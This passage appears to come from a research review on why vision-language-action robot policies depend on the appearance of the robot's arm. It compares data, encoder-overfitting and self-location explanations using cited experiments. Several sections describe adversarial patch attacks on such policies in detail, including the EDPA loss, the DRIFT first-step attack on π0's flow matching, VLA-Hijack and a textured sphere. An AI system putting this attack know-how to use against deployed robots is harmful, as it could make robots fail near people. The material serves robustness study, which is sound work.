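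There is also direct evidence that policies prefer some cues to others. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six robot policies on data in which two parts of the instruction always went together. For example, each colour occurred with only one type of object. They then gave the policies an impossible instruction, such as grasping a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. Among the runs that followed one of the two cues, about 79% followed colour for π0.5 and about 59% for OpenVLA-OFT. Colour was first or tied for first in all six policies' overall rankings of cues.

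That makes arm colour a plausible shortcut, but the experiment doesn't establish that policies use it. The colours in the experiment belonged to the objects and were part of the instruction, so a policy that followed them was partly right, whereas an arm's colour is never part of the instruction.

### Breaking the link between camera and task

To test their theory, Xing and colleagues used ten LIBERO tasks in which a Franka arm moves a bowl onto a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and each instruction names that starting place. The team split the tasks into two groups, showed each group only from its own range of camera angles during training, and then swapped the ranges for testing. A policy that had learned the tasks would go to the bowl, while one that relied on the camera angle would reach for a place where the bowl had been in training.

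People scored videos of the trials 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for ambiguous behaviour and 0 for an attempt at the right task, successful or not. When the camera ranges were narrow and far apart, policies took the shortcut and never completed the task. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced the shortcut and eventually produced some successes. More varied bowl positions also helped, except for Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction.

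π0 learned the shortcut during fine-tuning even though its developers had already trained it on a large and varied robot dataset. Varied pretraining therefore doesn't protect a policy from narrow fine-tuning data.

The experiments don't show how common such shortcuts are in practice, because the team deliberately chose camera settings near the point where behaviour changed. Widening two ranges around fixed centres also narrows the gap between them, so the benefits of diversity and proximity are hard to separate.

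In one experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own, and the success rate of MiniVLA, a small relative of OpenVLA, fell to zero in the swapped test. This fits the theory well. If ten equally common tasks share two viewpoints, five to each, the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint is about 0.46 (treating each viewpoint as a single position). It rises to 1 when every task has its own viewpoint. If ten laboratories each recorded their own task with their own robot, the same problem would arise with the arm, because its appearance would identify the task.

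### The test on a real arm

The team then fine-tuned π0 on an AgileX PIPER arm with two cameras. One camera recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, and the other recorded 20 of putting a snack bag there. Both bags were on the table every time, so the policy could tell which one to pick up from either the instruction or the camera view. The test swapped the cameras between the two tasks, with 10 trials per condition.

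| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object, seen from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The number of trials is small, but the improvement from 0.2 to 0.75 is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also larger than the theory would suggest. If half the demonstrations showed the third object, the normalised mutual information between task and camera would fall only from 1 to 0.4. The camera view still perfectly distinguished the two original tasks, so the policy could have kept using it for those. But training on one task seen from both sides seems to have stopped the policy from relying on the camera view in general.

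The policy may instead have improved just because it had more demonstrations. The comparison can't rule this out, because it doesn't include a run with the same amount of extra data from the original pairings. The synthetic images make this explanation less likely, since they removed most of the shortcut by adding only new views of existing demonstrations.

### Is the data really to blame?

Later work has confirmed the effect but complicates this diagnosis, because a change to the training objective reduced it. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the LIBERO camera test in which an ordinary policy never succeeded and had a shortcut score of 0.73. They then trained an encoder to produce similar features for a video clip and a visually altered copy of it, and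 trained the policy to predict those features for the next moments of the task as well as the action. The success rate rose to 0.58, and the shortcut score fell to 0.05.

The altered clips are extra data, so the team tested whether they were enough by themselves. On a separate benchmark of changes in camera, lighting, background and image noise, a policy trained on the same altered data with the ordinary objective succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the full method. Besides varied data, the policy needed an objective that trained it to ignore the variation, which behavioural cloning does only indirectly. The alterations covered viewpoint, surroundings, camera properties and image quality, but the paper doesn't list the robot's appearance among them.

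The claim that the training data holds too few robots is weaker than the claim that it holds too little variety. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, pretrained policies on data from one robot, the AgiBot G1, and fine-tuned them on others. These policies adapted about as well as, or better than, models pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, even though that collection included the test robot. This suggests that any bias from pretraining on one robot is fairly easy to correct. It doesn't show that the single-robot features were independent of the arm's appearance, because fine-tuning introduced the new arm, and the AgiBot data may also have been of higher quality.

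The same study supports the rest of the narrow-data explanation. Policies pretrained on data from a tenth of the scenes scored 0.33 on average, while those pretrained on the same amount of data from the same robot, sampled across all scenes and tasks, scored 0.46.

OpenVLA is still a problem for this explanation because it was trained on many robots. Fine-tuning may have narrowed the LIBERO versions again, and the π0 results make this credible. For the base model, a better reply is that each robot in the training data mostly appeared in its own tasks and scenes. OpenVLA's developers gave more weight to the more varied datasets and also tried adding DROID, but the model's accuracy on DROID stayed low throughout, and they removed it for the final third of training.

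The explanation becomes hard to refute if we can attribute the bias to the arm being constant when the data contains one robot, and to the arm being correlated with the task when it contains many. Testing the explanation requires predictions that distinguish the two cases. None of the experiments above provides them, because they changed the camera, the objects or the background but not the arm's appearance. Moving the camera is also an imperfect substitute for repainting the arm, since it changes where everything appears in the image.

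### What should happen if the arm, the robots or the cameras change

Suppose someone trains a policy on a single robot and then recolours the robot's arm. The narrow-data explanation implies that the policy's actions may change, but it doesn't predict the direction or size of the change, because training didn't determine how the policy responds to new colours. If the table also looked the same throughout training, repainting an equally prominent part of it should harm performance about as much. If recolouring the arm did much more harm, that would mean narrow data isn't the whole cause.

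A policy trained on pooled data should make more specific errors. Making a WidowX look like Google's robot should shift the policy's behaviour towards the tasks and movements in Google's data, much as the three policies reached for the Coke can. A colour that none of the training robots had should cause mistakes that are less systematic.

The effect of adding a robot to the training data should depend on what that robot does. If it performs the same tasks in the same scenes as the first robot, its appearance no longer predicts the task, and the policy can learn to treat the two arms' looks as interchangeable. If it performs new tasks in a new laboratory, it may only add another shortcut. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, found something similar when they adapted π0.5 to a new robot using 50 demonstrations from that robot and data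 from other robots. Adding more kinds of arms and grippers raised success only from 42% to 44% unless the data included matching demonstrations of different robots doing the same task. But they attribute this mainly to differences in how the robots move, so the result is weaker evidence about appearance.

Adding a camera should make a policy less sensitive to viewpoint, provided that every task appears from every camera. In the same study, more varied viewpoints and surroundings steadily improved success. But if all the cameras show the same white arm, its colour is still constant, and the policy should perform about as badly with an orange arm as it did when trained with one camera. If extra cameras alone made the policy tolerant of new colours, learning to ignore viewpoint must also have taught it something about ignoring appearance, which the simple distinction between constant and correlated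 factors doesn't predict.

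## Second explanation: the arm appears in every third-person training image

OpenVLA learned from many robots in many laboratories, but almost always from a third-person camera with an arm in view. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that the visual encoder overfits to the appearance of robot arms. They attribute this to robot datasets being much smaller than the internet collections used to train ordinary vision models, and to most robot images coming from third-person cameras, where an arm appears in every image and fills much of it.

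If the first explanation is right, and the problem is that the arm's look never varies or varies together with the task, the remedy is to film different robots doing the same tasks. That won't help much if the problem is how much of the arm the images show, because every third-person frame will still contain an arm. In that case, images that show little of the arm, such as those from a wrist camera, should help even if they all come from one robot.

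Xu and colleagues' explanation fits OpenVLA better, whose training data had many robots but mostly one kind of view. But it mainly explains sensitivity to robot arms in general. To explain embodiment-specific bias, we must also assume that the encoder learned the look of particular arms.

### Why the amount of arm might matter

The arm moves, and its position helps predict the next action. Appearing in every image can't be enough to cause overfitting, because the table also appears in every image, and a cue that never changes gives no information about the next action.

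Size could matter once a cue is informative. Suppose $n$ squares of the image all carry the same signal $z$ about the arm's position, and the policy outputs

$$\hat a=\sum_{k=1}^{n}w_k z=Wz$$

A training step changes each weight $w_k$ by the same amount, so it changes their sum $W$ by $n$ times that amount. A cue that fills 20 squares is therefore learned, at first, 20 times as fast as an equally informative cue that fills one. If the arm and a small cup predict the action equally well, the policy would rely mostly on the arm. Real encoders are far from linear, but the arm's size could plausibly make a policy depend strongly on it in this way.

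### An attack on the encoder's features

The evidence comes from an attack called EDPA, which Xu and colleagues designed to work without any reference to the robot's actions. It needs only the parameters of the encoders that turn the image and the instruction into vectors. Most of its objective is a measure of how badly the patch scrambles the image features:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(p_i,p'_j)/\tau)}$$

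Here $p_i$ is the feature vector for square $i$ of the clean image, $p'_i$ is the vector for the same square after the attacker adds the patch, $N$ is the number of squares and $\tau$ is a constant. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The attacker maximises $\mathcal{L}$ to make each square's features less like their original values and more like those of other squares. A second, smaller term rewards changes in how closely the image features match the words of the instruction.

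Xu and colleagues judged these patches to be arm-like too, more so for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT than for π0. They are better evidence about the encoder than the original, action-based patches. An action-based patch might look like an arm because the arm is involved in every movement, but EDPA's objective doesn't include movement.

However, the objective can also favor an arm-like patch for another reason. A patch square that looks like the robot's elbow gives the real elbow a competing match elsewhere in the image, which raises $\mathcal{L}$. The patch also has to look different from whatever it covers, which is often table or background. So a good strategy is to imitate something that appears in every image but is usually not under the patch, such as the arm. An encoder never trained on robots might yield arm-like patches for this reason alone, as long as the attacker used robot images.

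One could check this by attacking the encoder as it was before robot training. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran such an attack in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* to test whether policies inherit weaknesses. They optimised patches on Prismatic-7B, the vision-language model from which OpenVLA descends, using robot images but no robot policy. The patches still substantially reduced OpenVLA's success rate. Some of the drop would occur with any patch, since a plain grey square of the same size lowered average success from 68.8% to 48.2%. Pang and colleagues attribute the rest to features OpenVLA kept from Prismatic-7B, which had not been through OpenVLA's robot training.

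So a model can be vulnerable to patches without having overfit to arms, although robot training could still add to the vulnerability. How the patches look is better evidence about overfitting than how strong they are. If patches from the original model look as much like arms as patches from OpenVLA do, the resemblance comes from the attack images, and the overfitting hypothesis loses its main support.

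### Three models with more than one difference

Xu and colleagues' other argument compares failure rates. They ran EDPA on the four LIBERO task sets with patches covering 5% of the image. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a wrist camera, so for them the team put a separate patch in each view. The average failure rates (in %) were:

| Policy | No patch | Random noise | EDPA | Rise from no patch to EDPA |
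|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100 | 74.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 | 62.0 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 | 31.4 |

The ranking of the three models fits their hypothesis. OpenVLA had learned mostly from third-person images. OpenVLA-OFT received wrist images only during fine-tuning, and they suggest its encoder had already overfitted by then. π0 had wrist images from pretraining onwards and held up best.

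Most of the gap between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT reflects how much any patch, even random noise, disrupts each model. Measured from the random-noise condition instead of the clean one, the attack raised the failure rate by about 53 points for OpenVLA and about 50 for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA's failure rate had already reached the 100% maximum, so the comparison may understate its weakness to optimised patches.

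π0 differs greatly from the other two models under either measure, but cameras are only one possible cause. π0 started from a different vision-language model, PaliGemma, and trained on different robot data. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also receive joint readings, which OpenVLA doesn't. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in more than their cameras. OpenVLA-OFT inherited its encoder from OpenVLA, so we should expect those two to yield similar-looking patches whatever the cause. The visual comparison is therefore effectively between two families of model.

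The way a policy produces its actions also affects its robustness. *RobustVLA* (2025) compared π0 with π0-FAST, which has the same pretrained vision-language model and a similar design but outputs actions as tokens, one after another, as OpenVLA does. π0 instead refines a whole sequence of actions from random noise. π0 was more robust, and its advantage grew as the disturbances became more severe. This difference, rather than the wrist camera, could explain part of the π0 result in the table.

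### DRIFT: how robust is π0?

Tae and Lee (2026) argue in *DRIFT* that π0's apparent robustness is "largely illusory", because earlier attacks ignored how it generates actions.

π0 uses a method called flow matching. It starts with a sequence of random numbers $A^0$ and turns it into a sequence of actions in $K=10$ steps:

$$A^{\tau+1/K}=A^{\tau}+\frac{1}{K}\,v(A^{\tau},o)$$

The network computes $v$, the direction in which to move the numbers, from their current values and the observation $o$. Tae and Lee optimised a patch to change $v$ as much as possible at the first step only. An error at that step carries into every later one. When they applied the patch at a single early step and used clean images for the rest, the deviation shrank at first and then grew about threefold.

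They placed one patch in the wrist view, over the gripper, and optimised it on images from LIBERO's Spatial tasks before testing it on all four task sets. The figures below are the percentage of successes that each attack destroyed, averaged over the task sets:

| Patch in the wrist view | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.7 | 6.5 |
| Optimised on the final action | 13.2 | 30.5 |
| EDPA | 25.3 | 1.5 |
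| DRIFT | 99.8 | 99.3 |

The DRIFT patch covered only about 2% of the wrist image for π0, though attacking π0.5 required one four times as large. EDPA used the larger size for both models because it didn't work at the smaller one. Robots under attack typically closed the gripper within the first few control steps, long before reaching the object, and then kept moving with it empty.

Disturbing more steps made the attack weaker. Patches optimised against the first three steps eliminated 77.5% of π0's successes. The patch changes that most disturb an early step tend to conflict with those that most disturb a late one, so they partly cancel when added together. This helps explain how an attack on the final action, which has to work back through all ten steps, could make π0 look much safer than it is. The failure rate under any one attack is only a lower bound, because a better attack could cause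 more failures.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) optimised the surface pattern of a sphere of 3 cm radius using only the outputs of π0 and RDT-1B. In a two-armed simulation, the sphere reduced average success by 31.2% to 39.9%. Success still fell considerably when the sphere was visible to only one camera.

DRIFT's successful patch was in the wrist image, which rules out the simplest interpretation of Xu and colleagues' figures, that wrist images make a policy hard to attack. But the hypothesis is about the encoder, and Tae and Lee attacked the whole policy. π0's encoder could be less overfitted to arms than OpenVLA's even though its action module is easy to disrupt. EDPA's weak results against π0 and π0.5 are consistent with this but don't establish it, since an encoder might resist EDPA for many reasons unrelated to arms.

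DRIFT also offers evidence on whether a patch needs to resemble anything. When Tae and Lee let each pixel differ from plain grey by at most a tenth of the full brightness range, the patch still eliminated 97% of successes. Such a patch could be at most a faint picture of an arm. Patches also transferred poorly between models. One made for π0 eliminated 8.9% of π0.5's successes even at the larger size, and one made for π0.5 eliminated 24.7% of π0's. If both patches worked by imitating the same visible part of the robot, one might expect them to transfer better.

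### Experiments that change only the camera

Comparing wrist and third-person cameras within one model avoids most of these confounds. Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022) did this in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, before VLA models existed. They trained otherwise identical policies on one view or the other, then changed the table's height, its texture or the surrounding objects. When the task was to pick up a sponge with a real Franka arm, both policies succeeded in 85% of trials under training conditions. Under the changed conditions, the wrist policy succeeded in 52% and the third-person policy in 20%.

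Some tasks begin with the target out of the wrist camera's sight, and the policy needed the third-person view to learn those at all. Where the wrist view was adequate, adding the third-person view could make generalisation worse. In a set of six simulated tasks with objects in new positions, average success was 69.6% with the wrist view, 55.6% with the third-person view and 67.4% with both. Hsu and colleagues then penalised the policy for retaining information from the third-person image, and success with both views rose to 84.4%. Applying the penalty to both views instead reduced success to 51.8%. So the third-person images contained something that the policies were better off not learning in detail.

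Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, found a similar pattern with π0. They fine-tuned it to put a pen in a holder, with the table at one height, and gave it no joint readings. Then they varied which camera images it received. Each success rate (in %) comes from 60 trials on a real robot:

| Cameras | Table raised or lowered | Pen holder moved |
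|---|---|---|
| Overhead only | 21.7 | 13.3 |
| Overhead and one ordinary wrist camera | 86.7 | 26.7 |
| Overhead and two wide-angle wrist cameras | 98.3 | 58.3 |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras only | 100 | 100 |

When Zhao and colleagues moved the holder by 20 cm, the policy with an overhead camera never succeeded, while the one without it succeeded in 80% of trials. The model was the same throughout. They explain these results without mentioning the arm's appearance. Moving the table or the holder changes the overhead picture, they say, whereas a camera on the hand sees much the same thing as in training once the hand is near the object. Neither they nor Hsu and colleagues changed how the arm looked, so their results favour wrist cameras but don't show that third-person cameras do worse because policies overfit to the arm.

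A policy with two cameras may also make little use of one of them. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models*, tested Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images along with actions, on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO that includes shifted third-person cameras. The policy succeeded 80.5% of the time with both images, 66.6% with the third-person image blacked out, and 0.2% with the wrist image blacked out. For a public version of π0.5, they report corresponding success rates of 100% and 0% with one image blacked out.

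Huang and colleagues put more weight on the first half of this comparison. A policy that succeeds without an image doesn't need it, but one that fails may only be reacting badly to the black picture. The third-person view contains enough information for most of these tasks. A version of Cosmos Policy trained without the wrist camera reached 93.2% on ordinary LIBERO. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy without the wrist image succeeded in 92.2% of Spatial trials but only 53.2% of the long tasks. Policies with both cameras seem to rely on the wrist view because it is more convenient, at least for short tasks.

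Multi-camera models may be robust because they can rely on the wrist image when the third-person image changes. When the third-person camera was shifted, the ordinary Cosmos Policy dropped 19 points and the version without a wrist camera dropped 67. The policy with the wrist camera needn't have had better third-person features, because it could use the other image. For that reason, *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) leaves wrist images out of its simulated tests. A policy like this would probably also tolerate a repainted forearm, even if its encoder were badly overfitted to the old one. Reliance on the wrist image can't fully explain the π0 results, since Xu and colleagues attacked both views, but it makes task failure a poor measure of what the encoder has learned.

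Policies can also come to depend on the wrist camera's view. In *WARP-VLA* (2026), policies that did well with the usual camera mount got substantially worse when the mount shifted. Wrist images also often include the gripper, in nearly the same place in every frame. Adding them might therefore reduce the encoder's exposure to forearms and elbows but lead it to overfit to the gripper.

### What to expect with wrist images from the start, or with no arm

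The easiest way to test the hypothesis is to pretrain two copies of one policy on the same demonstrations, one with only third-person images and the other with wrist images as well. Both copies should use the same action method, joint readings and number of training images. If Xu and colleagues are right, the encoder that saw wrist images should change its features less when someone repaints the arm in a third-person image, and patches made against it should look less like arms. Adding wrist images only during fine-tuning should help less. The comparison has to use the encoder's response to third-person images, since the full policy might rely on the wrist images instead.

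Cropping or masking the arm out of the third-person images should have a stronger effect. An encoder trained on those images can't overfit to the arm, and patches made from them should no longer resemble an arm. The arm would also have to be removed from the images when the robot is in use, because otherwise it would appear as a large, unfamiliar object.

Masking can't separate this hypothesis from the first explanation, because taking the arm out of view also removes it as a constant or correlated cue. Two other experiments could separate them. One is to keep a single white arm but move the cameras so that it fills a tenth of the image instead of a third. If the overfitting hypothesis is right, the policy should depend less on the arm's appearance. If the first explanation is right, little should change, because the arm's colour still never varies. The other experiment is to keep the arm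 just as large in the image but show it in many colours across the same tasks. This should solve the problem if the cause is a lack of variety, but leave much of it in place if the cause is the amount of arm in view.

A policy trained without sight of its arm might also do worse at its ordinary tasks, particularly if it has no joint readings. If it performed poorly on the original, unrepainted robot, that would mean the policy needed information from the image of the arm, and relying on needed information is hard to describe as overfitting.

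## Third explanation: the policy needs to see its arm to know where it is

A robot can't plan a route to a cup without knowing roughly where its hand is. Fu and colleagues use this to explain the arm-like patches. They argue that a VLA model must first locate its arm in the image, then the target, and then work out how to move the arm towards the target. They call the first step visual proprioception. Visual self-location is a clearer name, because the step uses no joint sensors.

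On this account, an arm-like patch works because the policy treats it as the arm and plans from the wrong place. Wang, Han and colleagues had blamed the patches' arm-like look on restricted camera views, whereas Fu and colleagues think it comes from the control problem itself. If Fu and colleagues are right, the policy uses the sight of the arm to do its task, and more varied training data won't remove that reliance.

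### Planning from the wrong starting point

A two-dimensional example shows how an error in self-location changes a movement. Suppose the gripper is at $h=(10,0)$ and the cup at $c=(10,20)$, in centimetres. At each step the policy estimates the gripper's position, $\hat h$, and moves a tenth of the way from there to the cup:

$$a=0.1\,(c-\hat h)$$

With a correct estimate, $a=(0,2)$, and the gripper moves 2 cm straight ahead. Now an attacker puts an arm-like patch at $p=(30,0)$, which pulls the estimate towards it:

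$$\hat h=(1-\lambda)h+\lambda p$$

Here $\lambda$ is 0 if the patch has no influence and 1 if it completely replaces the arm. With $\lambda=0.5$, the estimate is $(20,0)$ and the action is $(-1,2)$. The gripper veers left, away from the patch, although the policy has located the cup correctly.

The error also persists. The gripper keeps moving until $\hat h=c$, which happens at $(-10,40)$, about 28 cm from the cup. If $\lambda=1$, the estimate never changes, and the policy outputs $(-2,2)$ at every step until the arm reaches its limits or the trial ends.

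This argument depends on the action format. A policy that outputs absolute positions could output $(10,20)$ wherever the gripper was. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same change in joint angles moves the hand differently depending on the arm's configuration, so a policy that outputs these changes needs even more information about the arm.

A wrist camera moves with the gripper, so the cup's place in its image already indicates $c-h$, and the policy doesn't need a separate estimate of $h$. Visual self-location should therefore matter most for a policy like OpenVLA, which has neither a wrist camera nor joint readings.

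Fu and colleagues support their account with maps of the model's attention, which highlight both the arm and the target. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured attention over whole LIBERO runs and scored its overlap with regions of the image from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The overlap was higher with the object and robot together than with the object alone (0.20 versus 0.15 for OpenVLA, and 0.22 versus 0.14 for π0.5), so attention isn't confined to the object.

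*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers some evidence about the order of the steps as well. A readout recovered the hand's position from a model's first layer, while the target's position emerged only between layers 12 and 21. This matches the proposed sequence, but the hand may be readable early simply because it is easy to see. An experiment has to add, change or remove the arm to show whether actions depend on it.

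### A plain picture of an arm

Fu and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a robot arm into the camera image, with no optimisation at all. They tested it on OpenVLA and two other VLA models. UniVLA learned a representation of actions from internet videos that had no action labels, and CronusVLA takes in several frames at once. Each failure rate (in %) comes from 500 simulated trials:

| Policy and task set | No patch | Random noise | Arm picture |
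|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 16.0 | 26.8 | 66.2 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 16.8 | 27.4 | 44.4 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 24.2 | 24.6 | 28.8 |
| OpenVLA, Long | 45.2 | 48.6 | 60.8 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| UniVLA, Long | 7.0 | 7.4 | 15.8 |
| CronusVLA, Spatial | 7.4 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| CronusVLA, Long | 13.8 | 14.2 | 15.2 |

An untouched picture of an arm caused far more failures than noise did for OpenVLA-Spatial, but for OpenVLA-Goal the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The picture had almost no effect on UniVLA-Spatial, and CronusVLA-Spatial failed less often with the picture than with noise. UniVLA-Long is the clearest case outside OpenVLA where the picture caused more failures than noise. Across all twelve combinations of model and task set, the picture caused failure in 23.5% of trials and noise in 16.1%, and the four OpenVLA versions account for more than four-fifths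 of that gap.

Fu and colleagues conclude that arm features are a "robust, universal focal point" for VLA models. These figures don't support "universal", but they also don't rule out that UniVLA and CronusVLA locate their arms visually, because a policy that was good at this would ignore a picture of another arm. The real arm is attached to a base and moves when the policy issues commands. CronusVLA receives several frames, so it might be able to use that movement to tell the real arm from the picture. The test is therefore informative mainly when the picture affects the policy.

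Even for OpenVLA, random noise is a poor control for a solid object with clean edges. The plain grey square in Pang and colleagues' tests raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by 20.6 percentage points. The arm picture raised it by 24.5, to 50.1%. The two studies may have placed their patches differently, so this is only a rough comparison, but it leaves open how much of the damage came from the picture showing an arm. (A whole rendered second arm, which Wang, Xu and Li later added to the scene, disrupted OpenVLA much more than the flat picture did.)

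Unrelated research accidentally provided a second test. *Homeward* (2026) describes a method that handles a moved camera by redrawing its image from the training viewpoint. When the method misjudged the camera's position, a warped copy of the real arm appeared beside the correctly drawn one. In one setting on LIBERO's Object tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 61.4% of trials with this extra arm in the image, compared with 76.0% without the method. Erasing the real arm before redrawing the image raised success to 88.4%, which suggests that the extra arm was the main problem.

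This did not generalise well. With a better camera estimate, erasing the arm left π0's success unchanged and reduced OpenVLA's success on the Object tasks. If OpenVLA were particularly vulnerable to arm-like distractions, one would expect erasing the arm to help it.

### Suppressing the real arm

Fu and colleagues also designed VLA-Hijack, an attack optimised to suppress the real arm and make the patch's features resemble those of a robot arm. To suppress the real arm, it changes the visual features the model normally extracts, especially where the model's attention is strongest.

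They made patches using OpenVLA and real images from BridgeData V2, then tested them in LIBERO on four versions each of OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA. The average failure rate was 63.68% with a patch and about 13% without one. With a patch, OpenVLA failed almost every time, and UniVLA failed in 73.5% of trials on average. CronusVLA failed in only 17.8%, up from 8.3% without a patch.

Patches made using UniVLA did no better against CronusVLA, whose failure rate never rose above 26.2% in either set of tests. Fu and colleagues did not make patches on CronusVLA itself, so the low failure rate may mean that the patches transferred poorly between models, rather than that CronusVLA doesn't use vision to locate its arm. The attack can work on quite different policies. When Wang, Xu and Li ran it on π0, the success rate fell from 85–95% to 8–40%, depending on the task set.

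The patches clearly look like arms, with joints, metallic textures and grippers. But unlike the original patches, they were optimized for an objective that rewarded arm-like features, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence of what the policy uses.

Without the attack's suppression term, the patches did little better than baseline against UniVLA, even though the optimisation still pushed them to look like arms. Fu and colleagues think that the real arm dominates the model's attention unless the attack suppresses it. But the suppression may cause most of the damage by itself. Its objective covers every square in the image and gives the most attended squares at most three times the weight of the least attended. Fu and colleagues themselves say that the most attended squares include the target as well as the arm.

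Wang, Xu and Li examined the encoder's features under this attack and found changes across the whole image. They suggest it may be hard to suppress the arm's features without disturbing others. A policy with scrambled features for the cup, the drawer and the arm will probably fail whether or not it needs to locate its arm. The components that make the patch arm-like do contribute to the attack, since removing either one weakened it. A useful control would keep the suppression but push the patch towards the features of another conspicuous object.

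Wang, Xu and Li also tried the reverse experiment on OpenVLA. They optimised patches to cause large action errors, but penalised changes to the features of the real robot. As they increased the penalty, the attack weakened until it was about as effective as random noise. This fits the idea that an attack has to interfere with how the policy locates the robot, although any strong constraint tends to weaken an attack, and they didn't try protecting the target's features instead. The result is also a little puzzling, because their feature maps show that an ordinary action-error patch mostly changes features at its own location.

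### A disagreement about the earlier patches

Fu and colleagues also use the arm picture to argue that earlier attacks missed something fundamental. Among patches made from real images, those from the earlier attacks caused average failure rates of 18% to 21% across the twelve models, compared with 23.5% for the plain arm picture. This comparison depends on how well Fu and colleagues reproduced the earlier attacks.

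For action-error patches made from LIBERO images, they came close to the 100% failure that Wang, Han and colleagues had reported, with rates between 92.2% and 100% on the four OpenVLA versions. The disagreement is over patches made from BridgeData V2 images, for which the original rates were already lower:

| OpenVLA version | Original study | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9 | 29.4 |
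| Object | 49.5 | 36.2 |
| Goal | 32.1 | 28.4 |
| Long | 60.5 | 49.4 |

The difference on the Spatial tasks is far too large to be due to chance. Fu and colleagues' wrong-direction patches were also weak. They were made from LIBERO images and caused failure in 55.4% of OpenVLA-Spatial trials, whereas the original study reported 100% and Wang, Xu and Li measured 94%. Differences in how the patches were placed or optimised could explain this.

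In the original figures, the BridgeData V2 patches caused an average failure rate of 57% on OpenVLA, compared with 50% for the arm picture. The picture may therefore seem more effective than optimised patches partly because the reproduced patches were weak. This doesn't affect the comparison between the picture and noise on OpenVLA-Spatial.

### Hiding the robot from the camera

If a policy locates its arm visually, hiding the arm should both disrupt the policy with an unfamiliar image and remove information that another source could partly replace. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Blackout vs. Freeze* by making parts of a simulated Franka robot invisible to one camera, without changing its physics. They trained versions of π0.5 and GR00T with and without proprioception, here the position and orientation of the hand and the positions of the fingers.

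The table gives success rates (in %) on LIBERO's Spatial tasks with parts of the robot hidden from the third-person camera. The wrist camera worked normally. Each figure comes from 150 trials. "Palm" means the body of the gripper without its fingers.

| Parts removed from view | π0.5 with readings | π0.5 without | GR00T with readings | GR00T without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 94.0 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
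| Arm links | 93.3 | 90.7 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| Arm links and fingers | 89.3 | 75.3 | 92.7 | 81.3 |
| Arm links and palm | 63.3 | 18.7 | 74.0 | 44.0 |
| Whole robot | 50.7 | 13.3 | 46.7 | 23.3 |

When the policies had no readings, hiding the robot lowered success more than hiding all the objects from the same camera. Hiding the objects left success at 36.0% for π0.5 and 57.3% for GR00T. In the benchmark *LIBERO-VPro* (2026), masking the gripper similarly hurt the performance of six models more than masking the target object or receptacle.

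This is the best evidence for visual self-location, but it concerns the hand rather than the arm. When only the palm was visible, π0.5 without readings still succeeded in three-quarters of trials. That makes sense because the policy's actions describe how the gripper should move. It fits less well with patches that look like arm joints, unless the encoder represents joints and palms similarly. The policy might also use the arm links when the palm is out of view, but these conditions can't test that because none of them hides only the palm.

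Missing information seems to explain much of the failure. A policy might also fail just because a scene without a robot looks unlike anything in its training data, but both versions of π0.5 saw the same image, and the one with readings succeeded almost four times as often.

Training with readings may instead have made the policy less reliant on images in general. For π0.5 this seems unlikely to be the main reason, because readings added only 6 points when the objects disappeared from the third-person view, compared with 37 when the robot did. For GR00T the two gains were similar, at about 25 and 23 points, so this explanation is still plausible. Suh and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of these differences could come from chance variation in training.

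None of this shows that a policy needs the arm to have a particular look. *Shadow* (2025) trained and tested policies on images in which a plain silhouette replaced the robot. The silhouette preserved the arm's outline and position but removed its colours and surface detail. This change had essentially no effect on success, in simulation or on real hardware. On one simulated stacking task, the success rate was 97% with ordinary images and 99% with silhouettes.

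Visual self-location explains why a policy might depend on seeing its arm, but not why it would depend on the arm being white. Dependence on colour may also require narrow training data, since a policy that has only seen a white arm can find it by colour.

### Do joint readings replace the view of the arm?

Suh and colleagues' results suggest that readings partly replace it. They raised success considerably when the robot was invisible, but still left it well below normal. On a real WidowX arm, π0.5 with joint readings put a block in a bowl in 9 of 10 trials when the third-person image was black. Without readings it never succeeded. (A black image hides the objects as well, so this isn't purely a test of self-location.)

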